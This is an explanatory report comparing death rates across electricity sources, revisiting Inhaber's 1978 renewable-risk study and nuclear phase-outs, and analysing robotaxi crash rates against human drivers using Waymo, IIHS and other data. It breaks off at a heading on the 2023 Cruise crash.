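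Finding more adenomas does not necessarily prevent more cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths. It also reports that doctors using AI remove 11% to 39% more growths that were never going to become cancer, and each removal carries a small risk. The veterans' trial found no such increase.

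The veterans' trial also did not measure how well doctors at the AI facilities performed without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), one of the letters about the Polish study, recommends regular sessions with the AI off to keep doctors in practice, and separate records of performance with and without it. If some AI facilities had held such sessions on randomly chosen days, researchers could have compared the results with those of doctors who had never used AI. That comparison is becoming harder because the veterans' health service has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News).

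## Coal, nuclear and renewable electricity: comparing deaths across technologies

Ways of generating electricity are hard to compare because they harm different people in different ways. Coal smoke shortens the lives of people downwind, a failed dam drowns people in the valley below, and installers fall off roofs while fitting solar panels. To put these harms on one scale, analysts count deaths per unit of electricity, usually the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

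The estimates in this table come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

| Source | Deaths per TWh | Harm counted | With other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Mostly air pollution from European plants | 93–224 worldwide |
| Oil | 18 | Mostly air pollution from European plants | 4–9 times higher worldwide |
| Gas | 3 | Mostly air pollution from European plants | 4–9 times higher worldwide |
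| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents, 1965–2021 | 0.04 without one dam failure |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents, 1990–2013 | |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima | About 0.07 with mining deaths |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents, 1990–2013 | |

The fossil-fuel figures come from *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), and the wind and solar figures come from an accident database that Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published in 2016. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relied on both studies in May 2026.

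On these figures, replacing coal with nuclear power has a risk ratio of about 0.001, so the switch would still reduce risk even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of ten. The ranking of wind, nuclear and solar means little because the differences between them are smaller than the uncertainties.

### What the figures count

Each estimate depends on its system boundary, which determines the harms that analysts count against a technology. The boundary matters most for coal. World Nuclear News' *Risk statistics on energy* puts deaths in severe coal accidents in the rich countries of the OECD at 0.157 per gigawatt-year from 1969 to 2000, or about 0.02 per TWh. Counting only those accidents would make coal look as safe as solar power. In China, where mining was far more dangerous, the rate from 1994 to 1999 was 39 times as high, but still only 0.7 per TWh.

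Air pollution causes nearly all deaths from coal, and nobody can identify the individual victims. So researchers estimate how much a plant's smoke adds to the pollution people breathe, then apply the increase in death rates that health studies have linked to that amount. According to Our World in Data, long-term effects account for 88% to 99% of the deaths in Markandya and Wilkinson's 2007 data. Markandya and Wilkinson also estimated 225 serious illnesses per TWh of coal power, which death counts exclude.

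The figure of 25 is probably too low for the world as a whole. European plants have strict pollution controls, plants in countries such as China tend to be closer to cities, and newer research has found air pollution more harmful than scientists thought in 2007. Applying the 2007 rates to the world's fossil-fuel electricity in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths a year. Our World in Data instead took recent estimates of all deaths from air pollution, attributed about 12% of them to electricity and arrived at 1.1 to 2.55 million. Dividing these figures by 280,000 gives the multiplier of 4 to 9 in the table. The multiplier is rough because it is the same for coal, oil and gas.

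For nuclear power, the calculation is short:

(433 deaths from Chernobyl + 2,314 from Fukushima) ÷ 96,876 TWh ≈ 0.03

Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation, not from radiation, so most of the nuclear death rate comes from a safety measure. The nuclear figure leaves out uranium miners, although the figures for wind and solar include some deaths in factories and during installation. An earlier version of the Our World in Data article included deaths in mining and milling and put nuclear power's death rate 97.5% below that of gas, which implies about 0.07 deaths per TWh. At that rate, nuclear power is slightly deadlier than wind instead of slightly safer.

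Cancers caused by low doses of radiation are harder to count, because they appear years later and look like any other cancer. Analysts commonly assume that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Sponsler (1980), in *Comparative Review of Risk Assessment, Safety Goals and Related Concepts*, describes a study that made this assumption. It projected that by 2010 nuclear power would expose the average American to 0.5 to 0.7 millirem a year, compared with 120 from natural sources. A widely used factor is a 5% chance of fatal cancer for every 100,000 millirem. For 300 million people who each receive 0.6 millirem, the expected number of deaths is:

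300 million × (0.6 ÷ 100,000) × 0.05 = 90 a year

If doses this small are harmless, the true number is zero. No health study could detect the difference among the roughly 600,000 Americans who die of cancer every year. The uncertainty matters much less for the comparison with fossil fuels. Even if Chernobyl eventually killed 100 times as many people as Our World in Data assumes, nuclear power would cause about 0.5 deaths per TWh, a sixth of the rate for gas.

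Hydropower's death rate depends largely on a single event, the failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975. Our World in Data attributes 171,000 deaths to it, or 97% of all deaths from hydropower accidents since 1965. Sovacool and colleagues used only data from 1990 onward, which excludes Banqiao. The toll is also uncertain. The table from World Nuclear News shows 29,924 deaths from severe hydropower accidents outside the OECD from 1969 to 2000, so its figure for Banqiao must be below 30,000. The larger toll includes people who died of hunger and disease after the flood. Using the smaller toll would cut hydropower's rate from 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour to at most about 0.25.

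### Inhaber's windmills and their coal

In 1978 Herbert Inhaber, a scientific adviser to Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, concluded that wind and solar power were far more dangerous than nuclear power. He took the argument to a wider audience in *Is Solar Power More Dangerous Than Nuclear?* He reasoned that sunlight and wind are dilute, so collecting them takes a lot of steel, glass and labour for each unit of energy. People get hurt mining the ore, making the steel and putting up the equipment.

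Inhaber used labour statistics to add up those injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a windmill needs 100 tonnes of steel per unit of electricity, that each tonne takes 0.01 years of work, and that injuries cause three lost days per year of work. The steel adds 100 × 0.01 × 3 = 3 lost days. He counted each death as 6,000 lost days so that he could add deaths to injuries and illnesses. As he later acknowledged, this treats a young miner's death in an accident and a 90-year-old's death a week early from air pollution as equal losses.

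His upper estimates, in working days lost per megawatt-year, were:

| System | Workers | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 73 | 2,010 | 2,083 |
| Oil | 18 | 1,920 | 1,938 |
| Methanol from wood | 1,270 | 0.4 | 1,270 |
| Wind | 282 | 539 | 821 |
| Solar panels | 188 | 511 | 699 |
| Solar thermal power | 101 | 510 | 611 |
| Solar space heating | 103 | 9.5 | 113 |
| Nuclear | 8.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

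The 539 days lost by the public is a surprisingly high figure for wind. Part of it came from burning coal to make metals, but most came from backup power. Inhaber assumed that wind and solar plants would need another source for the 25% of the time when there was no wind or sun and their stored energy had run out. He chose coal and included its pollution in the risk from wind. Rogers and Templin (1980), in *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources*, calculated that backup accounted for 64% of the risk for wind, 75% for solar panels and 86% for solar thermal power.

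Without the backup, wind still comes to about 300 lost days, solar panels to 175 and solar thermal power to 86, all well above nuclear power's 10. The rest of the gap depended on Inhaber's estimates of materials and labour, and Rogers and Templin of Canada's National Research Council found large errors there too. He had assumed 760 tonnes of materials per megawatt-year of wind power, while designs for large turbines needed 7 to 10. His maintenance figures implied a staff of eight for a turbine designed to run unattended. After correcting these errors and removing backup and storage, they got 11 lost days for wind, almost the same as for nuclear power. They did not believe that number either, because it still relied on the rest of Inhaber's analysis.

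John Holdren, an energy researcher at Berkeley whose work Inhaber had cited for nuclear risks, led the best-known attack on the report. He called it "by far the most incompetent technical document" he had ever known adults to distribute. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (1979) summarise his group's case in *The "Inhaber Report", Part 1*. They were Holdren's colleagues and did not try to be neutral, but readers can check many of their points against the report. Inhaber included construction risks for solar plants but not for conventional ones. He assumed that rock for dams and heat storage would travel as far as coal does, hundreds of miles, and that roofers and sheet-metal workers, whose jobs are very dangerous, would do much of the work on renewable plants.

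Holdren objected that coal and nuclear plants also break down and need backup, which Inhaber had not counted against them. He also argued that the first wind and solar plants would mostly save fuel, because existing coal and oil plants could burn less whenever the weather allowed. In that case, each unit of wind power prevents some coal pollution, and this should count in wind's favor.

Holdren is right about the first turbines on a grid, since the other plants already exist. His argument weakens as wind supplies more of the electricity, because another source has to provide power during a calm week. The harm from that source is part of the total risk of relying on wind. A 1981 article, *Energy Production Risks*, attributes part of the controversy to analysts who looked only at small additions to a system even when that was inappropriate.

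The same choice affects today's figures, which leave backup out. Suppose wind supplies 75% of a town's electricity and gas the rest. The combined rate is:

0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 3 ≈ 0.8 deaths per TWh

When gas backs up wind power, the combined death rate is about 20 times the rate for wind alone, and nearly all of the deaths come from gas. With nuclear power or hydropower from a safe dam as the backup, the combined rate stays near 0.04.

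Some critics wanted to narrow the boundary much further. The Atomic Energy Control Board's *Evaluation of AECB-1119, risk of energy production* (1978) recommended leaving out materials, construction and transport as well as backup. According to *Letters/energy* (1979), a letter in *Science*, renewables came out safer than conventional sources when construction and backup were removed. But a wind turbine burns no fuel, so leaving out its construction removes most of its risk. Inhaber was right that a fair comparison includes the whole chain. The letter's more damaging finding was that his risk estimates were about 100 times those of a team led by R. Caputo for solar electricity, 15 times theirs for coal and about the same for nuclear power, even though he had relied heavily on that team's data.

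In *Relative Energy Risk*, Inhaber later replaced the coal backup with the national mix of power plants and showed results with and without backup. He also pointed out that he had deliberately used high estimates for nuclear accidents. He conceded that his absolute numbers were approximate but maintained that the rankings were more reliable. Rogers and Templin's corrections cast doubt on this claim, because they cut the estimate for wind by a factor of 75 and brought it level with nuclear power.

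### Many small accidents or one large one

Deaths per TWh are an average, so they don't show whether people die one at a time or all at once. A frequency-consequence curve shows this by plotting F(N), the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people, against N. Analysts normally use logarithmic scales.

Suppose technology A kills one person every year, while technology B kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years on average.

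| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| F(1), at least 1 death | 1 per year | 0.001 per year |
| F(2), at least 2 deaths | 0 | 0.001 per year |
| F(1,000), at least 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.001 per year |
| Chance of no deaths in 50 years | 0% | 95% |

A's curve is at 1 per year and ends at one death, while B's is at 0.001 per year and stays flat up to 1,000 deaths. Adding F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on gives the expected deaths per year, because an accident that kills 1,000 people is counted in each of the first 1,000 terms. The sum is 1 for A and 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for B.

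B's danger is all tail risk, so even a 50-year record would probably make it look much safer than it is. Hydropower before 1975 was in a similar position. Researchers can draw the curve for fossil fuels and dams from thousands of past accidents, but they have to calculate much of the nuclear curve from models of how equipment might fail, because severe nuclear accidents are so rare. By these calculations, expected deaths from Western nuclear plants are very low, but the worst case could be very large.

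Some regulators treat B as worse than A. Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites limited accidents killing at least 10 people to one in 100,000 years, those killing at least 100 to one in 10 million years, and those killing at least 1,000 to one in a billion years. An accident ten times as large had to be 100 times as rare, whereas a limit based only on expected deaths would have required it to be ten times as rare. Technology B would exceed the limit for 1,000 deaths by a factor of a million. The guidance would not have restricted A, because A never kills ten people at once. Other Dutch rules, however, limited the risk to any one person living near a site.

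One argument for the extra weight is that a disaster does harm beyond its death toll. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town for years and leave nobody to rebuild it, whereas 1,000 separate accidents leave the communities where they happen largely intact. Another is that estimates for rare accidents are less reliable. Ehrlich and Ehrlich quote a technician who telephoned from Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, to report a type of failure that nobody had studied. If analysts have overlooked some ways B can fail, it may have disasters much more often than once every 1,000 years.

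But a death is no worse for the victim or the family because 999 others died the same day. Giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents also means accepting more deaths in total to avoid having many at once. If regulators count each of these deaths as ten, they should prefer a technology that kills nine people every year to B, which kills one a year on average. Analysts can instead account for indirect harms and uncertainty by estimating the cost of abandoned towns and using a higher probability where they distrust the models. That seems better than a fixed weight, since it shows readers how much each concern adds. In a comparison of power technologies, the US Department of Energy (1981) more cautiously argued for reporting catastrophes separately from expected deaths, partly because public fear of catastrophes can decide whether a technology survives.

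### When countries closed their reactors

Closing a nuclear plant removes the risk of an accident there, but another source has to replace its electricity. The study of low radiation doses that Sponsler reviewed also forecast that if the United States stopped building reactors, the expected number of meltdowns releasing significant radioactivity by 2010 would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Deaths and injuries in coal mines, however, would be about twice as high.

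Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce with and without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the study, adds that this held through 2019, even after allowing for the extra wind and solar capacity that the phase-out encouraged.

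Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of Germany's reactor closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the paper estimated about $12 billion and some 1,100 extra deaths a year, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the method. The closed reactors would have caused 1,100 deaths a year only if they had an accident that killed 11,000 people every decade. By the count used earlier, Chernobyl killed 433. Even if a regulator gave deaths in a nuclear accident ten times the usual weight, the closures would be justified on these grounds only if the German reactors would otherwise have had an accident more than twice as deadly as Chernobyl every decade.

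The pollution deaths are modelled, like all such deaths, and their cost in euros depends on the value economists place on a life. The study also compares the phase-out as Germany carried it out only with keeping the reactors open. A different phase-out, such as one that forced the dirtiest coal plants to run less, could have caused fewer deaths.

Some of the harm in Japan came from higher electricity prices, which rose after the Fukushima accident because all the country's reactors stopped and utilities burned more imported fuel. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, and the researchers used those differences to isolate the effect. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in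 21 large cities, home to 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

Neidell and colleagues compared deaths from stopping the reactors with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that stopping the reactors had probably killed more people than the accident. Our World in Data uses a larger toll for the accident, 2,314, but this is still lower than the estimate for stopping the reactors. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still includes the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

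That comparison is not enough to judge whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other reactors could not undo the accident, so the deaths from cold should be set against the deaths that another accident might have caused if the reactors had kept running. Nobody knew that number in 2011, and it depended on how well other plants could withstand a tsunami. The estimate also leaves out deaths from burning more fossil fuel, so the full toll of the shutdown was probably higher. But Japan was urging people to save electricity, and some may have turned down their heating for that reason rather than because of the price. Help with winter heating bills might have prevented many of these deaths even with every reactor shut.

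## Robotaxi crash rates compared with human drivers

A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver, within set areas and conditions. It does the same job as a human-driven car on the same streets, so the two are easier to compare than a coal plant and a dam. Miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure for both. Their crash records are hard to compare, because a robotaxi company knows exactly where its cars went and has to report even minor crashes to the government, while human drivers keep no such log and leave many of their crashes unreported.

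Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google, because it publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer with an air bag deployment. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that these were still the latest figures in late October and that the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

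The worst crashes are rare, which the percentages alone don't show. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94.8% reduction. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.948), and Waymo had about 3. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, whose categories overlap.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
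| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 |

A count of 3 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would double the risk ratio to 0.10, which would still be a 90% reduction.

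The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for the main types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
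| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining Waymo crashes, and in most of them another driver ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

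A two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers would have been hit from behind in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. If Waymo's cars were also hit from behind in most of their 88 crashes, other drivers run into Waymos about as often as they run into each other. In that case, Waymo has removed most of the crashes in which its own car would have hit the one in front, and it can do little about the rest.

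### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes motorways, because its cars have driven few miles on them. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company always knows when and where its own cars drove, but "for humans, it's not as easy."

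The next step is to weight the human crash rate by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 6 crashes per million miles in its busy centre and 2 in its suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the county's average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving there should be compared with a benchmark of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. The data do not allow a similar adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

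Waymo then corrects for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the air bag figures, which also show an 82% reduction, so the correction cannot account for much of the result.

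The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo explains why with an example in which two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and hits a human-driven car, the company records one crash in 100 miles. Comparing that rate with 0.5 makes the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as a human driver, though it crashed just as often. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's rate with the first figure instead of the second makes it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

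Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. Police records treat human-driven cars the same way, but the rule is fair only if human drivers and robotaxis cause such crashes equally often. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison would exclude this crash because it apparently involved no contact with the Waymo and because it happened on a motorway. The comparison also excludes robotaxi stoppages that block traffic without causing a crash.

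### The insurers' study

In July 2026, IIHS, the insurers' research institute, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covered crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles and human drivers drove 222 billion in the same metropolitan areas, again excluding motorways.

One group of researchers removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes across all operators and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. These judgments are subjective, but they fit the records, which show police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable.

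Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The results varied widely by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
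| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The early Austin figure is almost meaningless because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had 2. The data are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

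Most of the gap between 68% and 82% comes from the severity of the crashes counted. The 68% covers every crash worth reporting, including those that only dented a bumper. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. They left out seven Waymo crashes in which it was unclear whether anyone was hurt, but counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave a 72% reduction. Waymo's own researchers found the same pattern in the company's first 7.1 million miles, with a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes and an 80% reduction in injury crashes, as cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

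The human crash rates are harder to reconcile in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then operated mainly in the city itself, and they did not weight by location. Their human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Dense city streets are more dangerous than suburban ones, but even before that correction, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the other rate, which is a large gap. It matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected in Waymo's comparison.

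If we replace Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the lower one, corrected for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 625 injury crashes across the five cities, and Waymo's 183 would be 71% fewer. This probably understates the reduction, because it compares Waymo's driving in a crowded city with human driving across a whole region. Waymo publishes the crash and mileage data behind its weighting, so outside researchers can check which figure is more accurate.

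### Empty cars

Jang compared federal reports on robotaxis with a national sample of police-reported crashes and found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt, and nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 reportable crashes were empty. Among occupied robotaxis, the share of crashes with an injury was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. This estimate is rough because occupied cars may also travel at different times and on different routes.

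Waymo replies that its cars' air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that air bag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is good evidence that its cars also have fewer violent crashes. Having fewer people in danger is also a benefit, but empty cars transport no one. If a third of robotaxi miles were empty, each passenger mile would require 1.5 miles of driving, and a risk ratio of 0.18 per mile would become 0.27 per passenger mile.

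At a risk ratio of 0.18, Waymo's service would cause a net increase in crashes only if each mile of human driving were replaced by more than five miles of robotaxi driving (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6). Waymo understates its own case when it says that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80%, an increase it considers unrealistic.

### Drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars

The average crash rate for human drivers includes careful drivers as well as those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) raises the objection that beating this average does not show how a robotaxi compares with an attentive, sober driver. Teoh and colleagues accept both comparisons as legitimate, since the first compares robotaxis with how people actually drive and the second with how well they could drive.

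Waymo responds that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, including their drunk drivers. It also points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. In simulations, Waymo does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger.

Comparing Waymo only with sober, alert drivers could shrink its advantage considerably, but is unlikely to eliminate it. For a rough estimate, suppose that half of all human injury crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired or distracted, and that alert drivers would have avoided all of those crashes over the same miles. The expected number of injury crashes then falls from 1,024 to 512, and Waymo's 183 is still 64% fewer. Impairment and inattention would have to account for 82% of human injury crashes for Waymo to do no better than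 the remaining drivers.

Other critics say that comparing new robotaxis with ordinary cars, many of them old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. The recent models therefore had about 20% fewer injury claims than the average car (0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8), so modern equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's lead.

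The right benchmark also depends on whom the robotaxi replaces. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk gains far more safety than one who would have taken a taxi with a careful driver. Waymo says no public data are good enough to calculate crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not settle the comparison. Suppose a car has a true rate of r fatal crashes per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. If a fleet has driven n miles with no fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that:

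true rate < 3 ÷ n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was safer. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to drive that far. They conclude in the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone, and that some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but in a service already open to paying passengers.

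The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. Westword counted three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them (*Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas that month, an SUV struck a man who had walked into the road. Police told CBS News that he fell into the opposite lane and a Waymo then hit him (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). Waymo said that its car had slowed to about 5 mph and that the man struck its left rear.

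Each fatal crash raises the upper bound, so the fleet needs more miles to show that it is safer.

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to beat 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 711 million | 352 million |

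The last column is a closer comparison for Waymo, because the national figure of 1.09 counts deaths on all roads, including motorways, while the three Waymo cases are vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash came after June and outside the five cities, which leaves Waymo with two fatal crashes. If Waymo were as dangerous as human drivers, it would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence points towards fewer deaths but falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo says it has not driven enough to report a separate result for deaths. The expected six may also be too high, because nearly half of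 Waymo's reportable crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human ones, and crashes on slower streets are less likely to kill.

Counting only fatal crashes that a Waymo caused would give a count of zero and an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark would then also have to exclude crashes that other people caused, so it would fall below 2.2.

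A system that prevents most serious injuries will probably prevent many deaths, so serious injury rates give some indirect evidence about fatal crashes. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Kalra and Paddock called for methods like this that do not depend on mileage, but a simulation can only test dangers that its designers have included. The mileage record is also limited, because it combines many versions of the software and cannot rule out a new fault in the next one.

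### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

No other company's record allows a comparison this detailed. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles from July to November that year, or one every 55,000 miles. The article also says human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, so Tesla's crash rate looks nine times as high.

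Part of that gap comes from the mistake in the two-car example. Nationally, there is about one crash every 500,000 miles, but a human-driven car is involved in a crash about every 300,000 miles. Correcting this reduces the gap to a factor of about 5.5.

Some of Tesla's nine crashes may also have been too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Teoh and colleagues found that only 22% of crashes across all operators were serious enough. At that share, Tesla would have had about two such crashes, or 4 per million miles, which is close to the human rate. Tesla's true share was probably higher, because NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. Tesla heavily redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot judge how serious each one was. The early figures are therefore compatible with a crash rate anywhere from roughly human to several times worse, and the monitors may have prevented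 other crashes.

Even mileage figures are missing for most other operators. Teoh and colleagues found 10 reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 for Cruise, which General Motors owned and which stopped driverless operation in 2023. Waymo had 89, including those with a human supervisor aboard. Without each company's mileage, these counts can't be used to tell which was safest. Zoox's rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, worse than human drivers, if it drove 2 million miles, but 1 per million if it drove 10 million.

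Jang avoids the need for mileage data by comparing how often a vehicle hits the one in front with how often another vehicle hits it from behind. Human drivers as a group have a ratio of 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless cars in the more serious crashes, the ratio was 0.12. Without Waymo it was 0.14, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.45, so other companies' cars also seem much less likely to be the striking car in a rear-end crash. However, a fleet with a low ratio could still crash too often, and cars that brake abruptly would lower their ratio by getting hit more.

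Companies such as Baidu operate robotaxis in China, where American reporting rules do not apply, so neither Jang nor Teoh and colleagues could include those fleets. A fair comparison would need Chinese crash records and mileage for both robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets. In the United States, Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

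## Robotaxi failures that human drivers do not have

Waymo's cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but some robotaxi failures have causes that no human driver shares. Some of these failures cause harm without a crash. In the United States, a company that recalls its cars writes and files a report with NHTSA, even if the repair is only a software update. The official account of a fault is therefore usually the company's own.

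### The Cruise crash of October 2023

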